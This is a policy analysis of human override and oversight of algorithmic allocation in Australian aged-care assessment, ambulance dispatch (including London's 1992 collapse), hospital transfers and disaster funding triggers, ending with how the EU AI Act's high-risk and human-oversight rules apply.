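Suppose an assessor visits a man with advanced Parkinson's disease and thinks he needs level 6, but the software gives him level 5. If she could override it, she would change the level that afternoon and write down why. Because she can't, he has to learn that he can object, find out what the algorithm got wrong, and send a written request within 28 days. According to the explainer, people often don't know the reasoning behind their score. Someone who has dementia or lives alone is likely to find the process especially difficult, and may also be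 among those the algorithm has served badly.

He also goes without care during the review. The explainer estimates that an error of one level makes a difference of A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year. If a review took three months, he would miss care worth roughly A$1,300 to A$5,000. Backdating the money would not replace the help with washing he missed during those months.

A reviewer who accepts the assessor's answers may also have little legal room to choose a different level, because the rules tie each level to fixed criteria. A successful request for review presumably depends mostly on showing that an answer was wrong or missing.

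Reviews can still catch mistakes that an assessor made or shared, which an override by the same assessor would not. They also create a record that the department can search for patterns. But an appeal that takes weeks doesn't help a patient who needs a bed tonight, and it can also be too slow for someone who needs home care for a fast-moving disease.

The government moved towards earlier intervention under pressure. In June a three-month review of the tool left out human oversight (Egan, 2026, *Human oversight not part of IAT review*). On 2 July Rae promised a new escalation route. He said he expected assessment organisations to start it in "a very small number of cases" that the tool didn't neatly capture (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026, *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National*). This is a real improvement because a professional makes the first move instead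 of the older person. However, under the route as Liao describes it, assessors may only revise the answers they entered, and the algorithm still sets the funding level.

On 16 October the government announced a further review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. Press accounts differ on whether this is the final form of what it promised in July or an additional step. The number of cases will depend largely on how narrowly officials define "exceptional". If assessors referred even 1 per cent of 200,000 assessments a year, reviewers would have 2,000 cases.

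### Blaming the assessors

In February 2026, after newspapers reported that families found the results cruel, the department replied that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" and relies on assessors recording their advice first. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* interpreted this as blaming assessors for mistakes the department had forbidden them to correct. Monique Ryan, an independent MP, said the reply missed the point, because an assessor's input can be right while the algorithm's output is entirely wrong.

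The department did not explicitly say that assessors were at fault, but Pugh made a similar point at the Senate hearing when he said the tool is "only as strong as the information entered into it". That is true, and assessors should answer for the information they enter. An assessor who records that a woman can shower alone when she can't has caused the error.

An assessor can record everything correctly and still get a bad result. She might note in a free-text field that a woman's husband, who lifts her out of bed, is about to have surgery. The algorithm doesn't read those fields. Officials said the notes help the assessor write the support plan, but by then the software has already set the funding that the plan must fit. The formula may also give too little weight to a correct answer. The assessor can't fix either problem, so it makes no sense to hold her responsible for the result.

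Senators asked officials what the delegate decides if she can't change the level. Julia Atkinson, another official, answered that the delegate provides a check that the assessor has filled in the tool properly. On that account, the delegate approves the accuracy of the answers and not the amount of care. Yet the law calls the result her decision, and the older person receives a notice that suggests someone considered whether the level was right. (Who should answer for a decision like this is a question for the discussion of accountability.)

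The ban may also tempt assessors to adjust the answers. If an assessor believes a man needs level 6 but the software gives him level 5, she could describe his mobility as slightly worse and run it again. There seem to be no figures on how often this happens. Assessors who do this would regain their discretion without leaving a record, much as American transplant staff hid some of their departures from the organ list. An open override with a stated reason would be easier to audit and would not corrupt the data the department uses to improve the algorithm.

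### What the Ombudsman found

Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, investigates complaints about federal agencies. He published a report on the assessment system on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and that current law does not allow assessors to replace the system's decisions even when they judge them clinically inappropriate.

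Much of his criticism concerned secrecy. Public information did not adequately explain how answers became results, and he called the tool a "technological black box". A year earlier, a department official had written in an internal email that it was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions can be right, because outsiders cannot check even a simple formula until someone publishes it. The department released information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether experts could use that information to reproduce a person's result.

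He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier government scheme whose automated system miscalculated people's welfare debts. One called for plain-language explanations, a way to seek review and public access to the algorithms. The other called for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

The department defended its preparation by citing 22,000 trial assessments from 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which had informed changes to the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. A trial in which a person can correct the result provides little evidence of how the system performs when nobody can.

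The department had also not verified whether all assessors held the clinical qualifications it required, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays a report in the Guardian. This makes it harder to blame assessors for bad results, since the department was responsible for making sure they were qualified. It also complicates the case for an override, because its value depends on the judgement of the person using it.

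Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports Anderson's sharpest criticism, that the department had failed to understand "key components of the legal framework" it had created and might still not understand them. The most far-reaching of his ten recommendations is that parliament should let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. He also called for a full review of the assessment law and the rules behind the algorithm. Socialmag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) adds that he wanted clearer explanations of how to appeal, stronger audits and an independent clinical evaluation.

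He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically sound or establish how often they were wrong. One family told him that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months, which shows how serious a mistake could be. His report is strong evidence that the department couldn't show its system was fair, but it doesn't prove that assessors with an override would have allocated care better.

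### Parliament and the government's reply

By early July 2026, the Senate had already passed a bill to let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's result when, in their clinical judgement, it is wrong. The bill, introduced by the opposition's health spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and would give people assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believe the result was wrong. The government opposed the bill, which stalled in the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority (Aged Care Insite, 2026).

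In November a Senate committee made 19 recommendations in an interim report on Support at Home. According to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC news story, the committee wants the government to change the law immediately so that clinicians can override the algorithms during assessments. The committee extended its inquiry by a year, and senators from the governing Labor party said they would not comment further until the final report.

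The government has accepted that the system makes mistakes but has not agreed to give assessors the power to correct them. In March Rae said the tool was "doing a good job". By October he and the health minister said it "isn't always getting it right". The department only "noted" the Ombudsman's recommendation on overrides and pointed to its narrower escalation process. Ministers have announced an independent review of how the algorithms set funding and priority, and expect to publish its report in the first half of 2027.

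That review could answer the question the Ombudsman left open. According to the explainer, the best method is to assess many people, record what care they need, and then check whether the services they received led to good results. The explainer found no public evidence that anyone had done this for the tool. Instead, experts used people's assessment answers to estimate how much support they would need. A quicker test would be to have two clinicians independently assess the same sample of people without seeing the algorithm's result. The government's case for limiting overrides would be stronger if the clinicians often disagreed with each other, and much weaker if they agreed with each other but not with the algorithm.

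The wording of any new power also matters. "Not in the older person's best interests" is a very broad test. Almost anyone would be better off with more care, so an assessor could use it to raise nearly every level. Under a safer rule, she would have to name a fact that the questions missed or the formula clearly underweighted, such as a disease that will leave someone unable to walk within months. The new level could take effect at once, while a second clinician checked a sample of such changes and the department compared how often each organisation made them.

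## Can human authority keep pace with an emergency?

An Australian aged-care assessor who disagrees with a funding level could take an afternoon to explain why without leaving the older person worse off. An ambulance dispatcher may have a minute, and a coordinator evacuating a flooding hospital may have six hours. People can keep control in all these cases, but they have to do more of the thinking beforehand when they have less time.

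| Time available | Typical decision | Workable form of human authority | What people must prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to a few minutes | Sending an ambulance | Managers approve the rule; a dispatcher confirms or changes each choice | An accurate picture of where the vehicles are |
| Hours | Evacuating a district, moving patients, rationing a drug | A named person approves each decision | Names, deputies and criteria |
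| Days | Placing supplies, releasing aid money | Officials approve a trigger before the season starts | A threshold, and a way to stop or force the release |

### Which ambulance should go?

The simplest dispatch rule is to send the free ambulance with the shortest driving time. It is quick and easy to explain, but it can leave a busy area without cover.

Suppose ambulance A waits in a town and ambulance B in a village 15 minutes away. Each reaches calls in its own area in four minutes. A call comes from a farm between them, six minutes from A and eight from B. Whichever ambulance goes will be busy for an hour, in which the town can expect 0.6 calls and the village 0.1. (The numbers are invented.)

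If A goes, B has to cover the town and takes 15 minutes instead of four. The expected extra wait is 0.6 × 11 = 6.6 minutes. If B goes, A has to cover the village, and the expected extra wait is 0.1 × 11 = 1.1 minutes. Sending B, the more distant ambulance, therefore makes the farm patient wait two minutes longer but shortens the expected wait for other people by 5.5 minutes. Software that minimises the total wait would send B.

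The farm patient is certain to lose the two minutes, but the saving depends on someone in the town calling. If calls arrive at random, nobody there calls in 55 per cent of such hours. Two minutes also matter far more to someone who has stopped breathing than to someone with a sprained ankle. A sensible rule might send the nearest ambulance to every life-threatening call and consider cover only for the rest. A medical director should set that rule in advance, because no dispatcher can do this calculation with a caller on the line.

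There is little research on how such rules affect patients. *Modeling IN out-of-hospital emergency medical services* (Zahorka, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 183 publications from 2010 to 2024 and found that modellers mostly judged their work by response time and gave less attention to fairness between areas and crews' workload. Of 109 case studies that used data from real ambulance services, only 23 reported any form of implementation, which usually meant giving the results to policymakers and practitioners.

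A dispatcher can have information that the software lacks. She may hear on the radio that a crew is about to leave a hospital two streets from the caller, although the screen still shows the crew as busy. She may know that a crew has switched vehicles today, or realise that three callers are describing the same crash.

She also has time to use this knowledge if she starts from one proposal rather than a map of 50 vehicles. Accepting a good proposal takes a few seconds, and even the cautious dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial needed only about 20 seconds, so approval mode is feasible for most calls. If the dispatcher doesn't respond, the software could send the nearest ambulance, since she can still turn it round in the first minute or two with little time lost.

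### London, October 1992

All of this depends on the dispatcher being able to see and correct the information the software uses. In 1992 the London Ambulance Service took that ability away from its staff. The fullest account is South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993). The system used a rules-based algorithm, but a learned model would depend on the same information about vehicles.

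Under the old method, a call taker wrote the details on a paper form, and a conveyor belt carried it across the control room. An allocator for one of three divisions chose an ambulance, and a colleague telephoned the station or radioed the crew. Stations and crews had some influence over which vehicle went. Managers considered this custom outdated and expected an impartial computer to end it.

The new system tracked vehicles automatically, while crews pressed buttons on a terminal to report whether they were free. The software proposed the nearest available ambulance. If that ambulance could arrive within 11 minutes, the call taker could accept the proposal and dispatch the ambulance. An allocator had to decide only when the journey would take longer.

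Months of partial use exposed many faults. Radio messages failed to get through, crews' reports were incomplete, and an error in a formula hid every 53rd vehicle in the fleet. The service coped because allocators had paper copies, worked alongside radio operators and could override a bad proposal.

At 7 a.m. on 26 October, managers switched to the full system. Staff now used only the computer's proposals and had no paper backup. Managers also rearranged the room, separated the allocators from the radio operators, told staff to keep radio conversation to a minimum and merged the three divisions into one London-wide operation.

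The early morning was quiet, and staff could handle the errors. As calls increased, the system had the wrong position or status for more and more vehicles, and allocators could no longer easily spot and correct the mistakes. The system sent several ambulances to the same incident, or sent one that was not the nearest. Because it listed fewer ambulances as free, it had to search a wider area, which took longer.

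Each irregularity also generated an error message, and messages that nobody dealt with generated more. They scrolled off the top of the screen faster than staff could read them. Someone cleared the queue to speed up the system, which probably left more calls without an ambulance. People rang back to ask where their ambulance was, but there were too few call takers, and the average ringing time peaked at about ten minutes. Crews who arrived late met angry people, and some may have responded by pressing the buttons in the wrong order or taking another vehicle, which made the system's information even worse.

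The service carried fewer patients on each of the two days than its daily average for October, although managers suggested that the days had been unusually busy. When adjusted for people ringing back, the number of calls was only 6 per cent above average, so the failure itself had caused many of the calls. According to The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss*, some ambulances took several hours to arrive, and the chairman of the service's board resigned when the inquiry reported. No coroner's court had concluded that a late ambulance caused a death.

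The software had not changed in any way that mattered in the weeks before the collapse, but the way people worked with it had. This is good evidence that staff had been keeping a faulty system working. It doesn't show that losing the override alone caused the collapse, because managers changed so much else the same morning.

On the afternoon of 27 October the service went back to printed call details and local choice of vehicles, with extra call takers. This worked reasonably well until shortly after two in the morning on 4 November, when the computer locked up. A programmer had left in code that used up a little memory every time the system sent an ambulance. The backup computer didn't take over because nobody had tested it with the printers that managers had added as a stopgap. Staff replayed the voice tapes to make sure they had lost no calls, then carried on with paper, telephone and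 radio. The disruption was small because the night was quiet.

South West Thames Regional Health Authority's inquiry still wanted London to have computerised dispatch, but recommended that the software's proposals return first as suggestions to human allocators. It said call takers should send ambulances themselves only after everyone trusted the proposals, and then only within a limit such as ten minutes' travel. It also doubted that people could control so many vehicles across the whole of London, rather than one division at a time. Merging a control room's areas to help the software may therefore make it impossible for people to exercise their authority.

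Later systems still need a fallback. London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) describes another failure. By then the service received 1.6 million calls a year and had contingency plans for computer faults.

### Which hospital should take the patient?

Once a patient is in the ambulance, the crew need a hospital that will accept them. In South Korea, crews have usually telephoned emergency departments one after another. *A Novel Artificial Intelligence–Enhanced Digital Network for Prehospital Emergency Support* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of CONNECT-AI, a system that used machine learning to speed up the search. It predicted what treatment the patient would need, checked live data on beds and crowding, and gave the crew a ranked list of hospitals.

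The crew still chose the hospital, but the system changed what hospitals had to do. An ambulance could set off without calling unless the hospital had signalled that it couldn't accept the patient, so the hospital was in veto mode. For hospitals that showed as unavailable, the system used approval mode, in which the crew could send a request to several of them at once and leave when one accepted.

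The study covered nine emergency departments in north-west Seoul and the neighbouring city of Goyang. Starting in April 2021, each area had 16 weeks with the system and 16 without, in opposite orders. The study was not randomised, and crews could choose not to use the system. Only 2,226 of the 14,853 patients travelled with it switched on. The main measure was the share of journeys that fell in the slowest quarter.

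| | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Median journey to hospital | 9 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Unusually long journeys, all patients | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Unusually long journeys, patients with fever or breathing symptoms | 36.5% | 30.1% |
| Deaths in the emergency department | 1.5% | 1.1% |

Overall, the system did slightly worse than ordinary practice on the main outcome, a statistically significant difference. One area improved and the other got worse. The difference in deaths could easily be due to chance.

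The improvement for patients with fever or breathing symptoms was also significant. During the pandemic these patients needed an isolation room, so a list of hospitals that had one could save a crew several calls. Most other patients were easy to place without the list. Crews also used the system more often for difficult cases, which could make it look less effective overall than it was.

Selection could also make the system look better than it is. When a hospital sent a live acceptance, only 19.6 per cent of journeys were unusually long, but a hospital that answers promptly probably has room. Among patients who went to a hospital the system recommended, 0.64 per cent died in the emergency department, compared with 1.54 per cent without the system, but crews may have ignored its recommendations for their sickest patients. The review by Gao and colleagues mentions the lower mortality and the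 benefit for feverish patients but leaves out the overall rise in long journeys, which makes the trial look more successful than it was.

Kim and colleagues may have missed a benefit because they started timing when the ambulance left the scene. Their measure would not include minutes that a crew saved on telephone calls before leaving.

Hospital staff seldom answered the crews' requests. Kim and colleagues suggest that staff were too busy treating patients, and that they found it hard to promise a place because they had little control over crowding in the emergency department. Approval mode worked badly here because it relied on replies from the busiest people in the system. Letting an ambulance set off unless the hospital objects suits this decision better, as long as the hospital's bed data are only minutes old.

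### Who may ration, and by what criteria?

Staff usually have hours to evacuate a district or move patients between hospitals, which is enough time for a person to approve each decision. They lose some of that time if they first have to find out who can give approval. ASPR TRACIE therefore advises hospitals to settle in advance who may make which decisions under crisis standards of care, and how. The hospital's plan should also include the criteria for rationing, although these may change as the emergency develops.

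For a drug shortage, the guidance lists steps of increasing severity. The hospital can substitute a similar drug, keep the scarce one for patients who will benefit most, or change how staff give it so that it goes further. Staff should take a resource from one patient to give it to another only in unusual situations. A hospital could let its chief pharmacist order a substitution alone, but stopping someone's treatment needs several people with expertise in medicine, ethics and law.

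Scarce intensive care should be allocated by individually assessing each patient's short-term prognosis with the present illness. This assessment takes judgement and therefore time, and some existing procedures are far too slow. A hospital may ordinarily spend weeks deciding that a treatment no longer benefits a patient. ASPR TRACIE asks ethics committees to work out beforehand how to do this fairly in much less time.

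It also accepts that the first hours of a sudden disaster will not go to plan, because bedside clinicians may have to make decisions before anyone knows how many patients are coming. If a forecast shows the surge coming, the hospital may be able to skip this improvised phase. This is a strong reason to run forecasts in the background, because a warning days ahead gives people time to make decisions they would otherwise have to make in minutes.

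Many crisis plans give rationing decisions to a triage officer who is not treating any of the patients involved. Suppose a doctor has looked after a man on a ventilator for six days, and a woman with a better chance of survival arrives who also needs one. The doctor owes the man her loyalty, has talked to his family and has never met the woman. The doctor may find it almost impossible to compare the two fairly, and whatever she decides, she will have to go back to his bedside. A triage officer can see the whole list and apply the same criteria to everyone, which leaves the doctor free to keep arguing for her patient.

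A drawback of the separation is that the officer knows less about each patient. If the record doesn't show that the man began to improve this morning, the officer could apply the criteria perfectly and still make a bad decision. The doctor should therefore supply the clinical facts and have a few minutes to correct errors before the decision takes effect. One officer also can't assess 40 patients in an hour, so a large hospital will need several officers on a rota.

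Time and human control don't guarantee a good decision. The news organisation Grist describes a mudslide that killed 23 people in Montecito, California, when heavy rain followed the Thomas Fire of 2017. Santa Barbara County had told people in the "voluntary" evacuation zone to stay alert and be ready to leave, when most of them should have left at once. Faster software would not have helped residents who thought the warning was optional.

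Software can now draft a response plan within seconds. Domfeh and Dancy describe one such tool, DisasterResponseGPT, which uses a language model and leaves people to validate the result. If the draft saves a manager two of the six hours she has, she could use that time to check whether the plan suits the roads, shelters and people in her county.

### Approving the trigger before the flood

When a forecast gives several days' notice, people have plenty of time to read a recommendation. The delay usually comes from raising money and agreeing that the situation is bad enough to spend it. Aid agencies have responded with *anticipatory action*, in which they agree on a forecast threshold, a budget and a list of activities before the dangerous season. When the forecast passes the threshold, the agencies release the money without a new debate. People exercise their authority mainly by approving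 the threshold in advance.

Approving a forecast threshold for early help means accepting some false alarms. Suppose the help costs C and prevents harm worth L if a flood comes. If the probability of a flood is p, acting is worthwhile when p × L exceeds C, or p > C / L. A threshold of 50 per cent therefore makes sense if early help prevents at least twice its cost in harm. Even with perfectly calibrated forecasts, up to half of the activations at that threshold could be followed by no flood. Unneeded sandbags are harder to defend than cash for poor families, which still does some good in a dry year and so justifies a lower threshold.

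One successful activation was in Bangladesh, where the United Nations' Central Emergency Response Fund had backed a plan for floods on the Jamuna River. Agencies would prepare if a forecast made up to about ten days ahead showed a better than 50 per cent chance of a flood so severe that it happens about once in five years. They would act if a national forecast five days ahead showed the river passing its danger level by a set margin. In July 2020 the forecasts met both conditions, and the fund released US$5.2 million. The World Food Programme sent about US$53 to each of some 23,000 households.

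The second trigger could also have stopped the payout. If the five-day forecast had shown the river staying low, the agencies would have spent money on preparation but not handed out the cash. The head of the fund had approved the plan and could presumably still have refused to release the money, but the plan was meant to work without a new decision.

A trigger can also fail to go off when it should, and then an override has to release money instead of stopping it. Malawi bought drought insurance for the 2015–16 season from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency. Payment depended on a computer model's estimate of how many people the drought had affected, not on a forecast, but the threshold was likewise fixed in advance. The model estimated about 21,000 people, too few for a payment, while the government estimated that about 6.5 million needed food.

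The model was based on a slower-maturing maize than most farmers had planted. African Risk Capacity corrected this and agreed to pay about US$8.1 million, but the money arrived in January 2017, roughly nine months after Malawi had declared a disaster. Malawian officials could see the hunger but had no power to release the funds. If they could release funds on their own, the government would have a reason to declare a drought, because it receives the money. It might be better to let officials call in an independent panel, which would have perhaps ten days to check the crops and the authority to order a payment.

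Whoever approves a trigger should therefore also decide who can stop a release, who can demand one when the model misses a disaster, and how long each has to act. A trigger for moving supplies needs the same rules. In the earlier ventilator example, the coordinator could have stopped the lorry on Monday morning but not after snow closed the road.

### No signal and one member of staff

Any of these arrangements can fail because the software is unreachable or nobody is on duty. Of the products in the RAND survey by Jensen and colleagues, about 78 per cent need a continuous internet connection, 11 per cent tolerate short interruptions, and only 10 per cent work fully offline. Floods and storms often bring down the connection when an agency needs the tool. An agency can also lose access if the vendor's servers fail.

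Jensen and colleagues suggest asking a company what happens if the connection drops during an incident for ten minutes, or for a day. A saved copy of the last map may be enough for ten minutes, but for a day the agency needs people who can work without the product. They may have to manage without the company's help too, since 68 per cent of the companies don't publicly advertise round-the-clock technical support, though some may provide it under contract. During a disaster, 44 per cent of the products also add to the work because staff have to keep supplying data.

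Small agencies have very few people to oversee an AI system. More than half of local emergency-management agencies in the United States reportedly have one full-time employee or none. An employee who works 40 hours a week is off duty for more than three-quarters of the week. If the agency's system could act unless someone vetoed it, it would act during those hours with nobody watching. If it needed approval first, a recommendation made on Friday evening might wait until Monday.

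Calling the arrangement "human oversight" doesn't provide anyone to make decisions during those hours. The agency could limit automatic action to steps that are easy to reverse, such as putting a shelter team on standby, and have a state or regional duty officer approve the rest. Triggers approved in advance also suit a small office, because its one manager can work them out during a quiet month. She would still need a deputy who knows how to stop the automatic actions.

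Lack of expertise can be as serious a problem as lack of time. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias hit the Gulf Coast, an emergency manager in an Alabama county published an incorrect graphic, made with an AI chatbot, of where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the coast. A meteorologist told Laura Myers, a disaster expert at the University of Alabama, about the mistake, and she told Grist, which reports no harm from it.

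The manager had complete authority over that graphic, and nothing went out until a person chose to publish it. Another manager, Rob Dale of Ingham County, Michigan, told Grist that he would let a chatbot draft an alert but would want to control when it was sent. Dale used to be a meteorologist, so he could probably recognise a bad wind map. A manager without that training needs someone to call before publishing a map, and the county should post that person's number before the next storm.

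## What does the law require?

The law requires human authority over some allocation software. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on overriding and stopping a system, but hospitals and ambulance services don't have to follow them yet. An older EU rule on automated decisions, in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies. In the United States, a White House memorandum binds federal agencies, and other rules prohibit health insurers from letting software refuse care. Canada has a directive for its federal departments.

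| Rule | Who must comply | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III | Suppliers and users of the software | Adopted; applies from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Suppliers and users of the software | Adopted; applies from 2 August 2028 |
| European Commission guidelines on what is high-risk | Nobody, since they only interpret the Act | Draft |
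| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that process personal data | In force since 2018 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | In force; main deadline was 3 April 2026 |
| Medicare Advantage rules and California's SB 1120 | Health insurers | In force |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments | In force |

### Which uses are high-risk?

The AI Act divides responsibility between the *provider* and the *deployer* of a system. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. If a software company sells a bed-allocation tool to a hospital, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer, but a hospital that builds its own tool is both.

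The Act's demanding duties cover only *high-risk* systems. For stand-alone software, Annex III lists the uses that qualify, and two entries concern allocation. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services, including health care, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Point 5(d) covers systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services, set priorities for dispatch, or triage emergency patients. Point 5(d) is not limited to public authorities, so it can also cover a private ambulance company's software.

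The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) extend point 5(a) to the order in which people get help. Their examples of high-risk systems include one that divides limited home-care hours among people who are all entitled to them. They also include one that flags benefit claims for a person to investigate, because a flag can delay or stop a payment. On that reading, a public authority could not avoid the high-risk category by adopting Nowak's rule that software may queue people but not reject them. Nowak points out that an aid organisation's own list clearly falls under point 5(a) only when the organisation acts for a public authority.

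For point 5(d), the draft includes a tool that listens to emergency calls and helps the call-taker recognise a life-threatening condition. The cardiac-arrest model in Copenhagen fits that description quite well. The draft excludes a tool that transcribes poor-quality calls and picks out keywords, because it doesn't classify the call. But the difference between the two is small, since a call-taker who sees "not breathing" in red at the top of the screen will probably treat it as an alert.

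The European Commission bases classification on the system's intended purpose, so a dispatch tool is high-risk whether it works in approval mode, in veto mode or with no human involvement. Having someone click "accept", the trick that Green described, doesn't change the tool's category.

The Act has another gap because it covers only "AI systems", which must infer how to produce their outputs. Its recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people. The American organ list and the Norwegian symptom cards would therefore probably fall outside the Act, however much depends on them. The Australian home-care tool would be a harder case because its rules are fixed, but its designers used thousands of assessments to build them.

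### The exemption for preparatory tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a tool that falls within a listed use but doesn't materially influence the outcome of decisions. The provider makes this assessment itself. The tool must meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate files;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
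- it compares completed decisions with past patterns, and can change them only through proper human review;
- it performs a preparatory task before an assessment.

The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly. Preparatory work includes indexing, searching and linking files, or giving a case handler general information such as the relevant legal provisions. A tool that produces a specific recommendation or evaluates the case is no longer preparatory. A tool that scores or ranks cases is also unlikely to count as narrowly procedural.

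Even if a tool meets one of the conditions, it is always high-risk if it does *profiling* within a listed use. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health or likely behaviour. Regulators should also assess several components as one system if together they materially influence decisions about individuals. A vendor therefore can't avoid high-risk status by selling a forecast and a ranking as two modules that work together.

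The draft uses wildfire examples to illustrate which software is high-risk. Software that models how a fire might spread, with no link to dispatch, is outside point 5(d). Software that interprets weather risks to help a commander decide where to place firefighters in advance falls under point 5(d) but is exempt as preparatory, because analysts and the commander evaluate and confirm the priorities. Software that clearly recommends which staff to send is high-risk, even though people still decide.

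This gives providers a workable test, but it may give too little weight to early decisions. In the winter surge, sending eight ventilators to Hospital B on Monday determined what the coordinator could do on Thursday. Yet software that guided Monday's choice could qualify for the exemption, while software that ranked patients on Thursday probably couldn't.

### Three tools put to the test

Suppose the three hospitals in the winter surge are public hospitals in an EU country, and all their software uses machine learning.

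The first tool forecasts how many intensive-care beds Hospital A will need each day next week. It doesn't evaluate anyone's eligibility or dispatch anyone, so it is outside both points and doesn't need the exemption. The European Commission takes the same view under point 5(d) of a tool that estimates patients' healing time for room and bed management. Those estimates concern individuals and may well be profiling, but profiling matters here only if the tool falls within a listed use. If a hospital began using the estimates to choose who gets the last bed, the tool could fall within one.

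The second tool ranks Hospital A's patients for transfer to Hospital C by predicted risk. The draft has no example of a transfer list, so the tool's category is less certain. A provider could argue that the list determines where patients receive care, not whether they are entitled to it. That is a fair argument when the list covers recovering patients moving to a hospital nearer home. But when Hospital C has only one bed with a nurse, the order determines who gets it, much as it does with scarce home-care hours. The list could also count as emergency triage under point 5(d).

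If the list falls within a listed use, the exemption won't apply. A ranking is too substantial to be a narrow procedural task, and a recommendation to move a particular patient isn't preparatory. Predicting each patient's risk from personal data is also profiling, which alone rules out the exemption.

The third tool assigns ambulances to calls. It falls directly under point 5(d), and asking a dispatcher to confirm each assignment doesn't exempt it. The software in the Swedish trial, which showed dispatchers which of two waiting patients was sicker, would also be high-risk because it helped set priorities for dispatch.

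| Tool | Within Annex III? | Exempt as preparatory? | Likely result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed forecast | No | Not needed | Not high-risk | Feeding it into a system that ranks patients |
| Ranked transfer list | Probably | No, because it ranks and profiles patients | High-risk | Using it only for routine moves that affect nobody's access to care |
| Ambulance dispatcher | Yes | No, because it selects the response | High-risk | Replacing the learned model with fixed rules |

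As the last row shows, under the definition a service that sends the nearest ambulance by a fixed formula may owe none of the Act's high-risk duties, while one that predicts driving times with a learned model owes all of them. This is odd because fixed-formula software caused the collapse of London's ambulance dispatch in 1992.

If a hospital buys one package for all three jobs, and the forecast feeds the ranking, which feeds the ambulance assignments, the whole package is probably one high-risk system, including the forecast. Keeping the forecast in a separate tool that no other system reads automatically, as with the read-only account described earlier, simplifies both the safety case and the legal case.

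### What the provider must build

Article 14 contains the Act's rule on overrides. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
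- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output, in any particular situation;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

The fourth item rules out a design in which staff can only enter answers and accept the result. A high-risk system that worked like Australia's home-care tool would be hard to reconcile with it.

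But the article doesn't require approval mode. Only systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features need separate human verification before anyone acts on an output, and at least two people must normally confirm the match. An ambulance service could therefore run a dispatch tool in veto mode if that suits the risk and the dispatcher can still step in. The power to reverse an action is of little use when nobody can undo it, as with a patient transfer by helicopter, so the provider would need to build in a chance to refuse beforehand.

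A factory robot is in a "safe state" once it stops moving. When a dispatch system stops, emergency calls keep coming in, so stopping is safe only if staff can still see where the ambulances are and dispatch them by hand. Neither the provider nor the ambulance service can guarantee this alone, which Article 14 allows for by dividing oversight measures into those the provider builds into the system and those it identifies for the deployer, here the ambulance service, to carry out.

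Article 14 gives little detail on how well the oversight measures it requires have to work. A provider can explain automation bias in a manual and put an override button on every screen, and staff may still miss most of the system's errors. Gaube and colleagues wrote their framework partly in response to Article 14, because rules that call for human oversight usually don't specify what it should involve. They propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A regulator who adopted that measure would ask a hospital what share of errors its staff caught, as well as checking that the override button worked.

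### What the hospital must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a hospital or ambulance service that deploys a high-risk system to use it according to its instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That support ought to include time. A hospital that gives one bed manager 100 recommendations an hour would struggle to argue that it had supported her. No court has yet had to decide how much support is enough.

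Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system is used to make or help make decisions about them. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them.

Article 27 also requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to complete a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use most Annex III systems, and to keep it up to date. According to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, the assessment covers how and how often the organisation will use the system, whom it will affect, the specific risks to them, the arrangements for human oversight, and what the organisation will do if those risks occur.

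For the transfer list, such an assessment could cover whether patients from poorer districts move further from their families, who replaces the bed manager at night, and how quickly the hospital would stop using the list if its predictions began to fail. The London bed forecasts needed a safeguard similar to the last of these when Omicron arrived. Because the assessment only records what the hospital promises before launch, it would not provide the experimental evidence that Green wanted.

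### When the AI Act's duties begin

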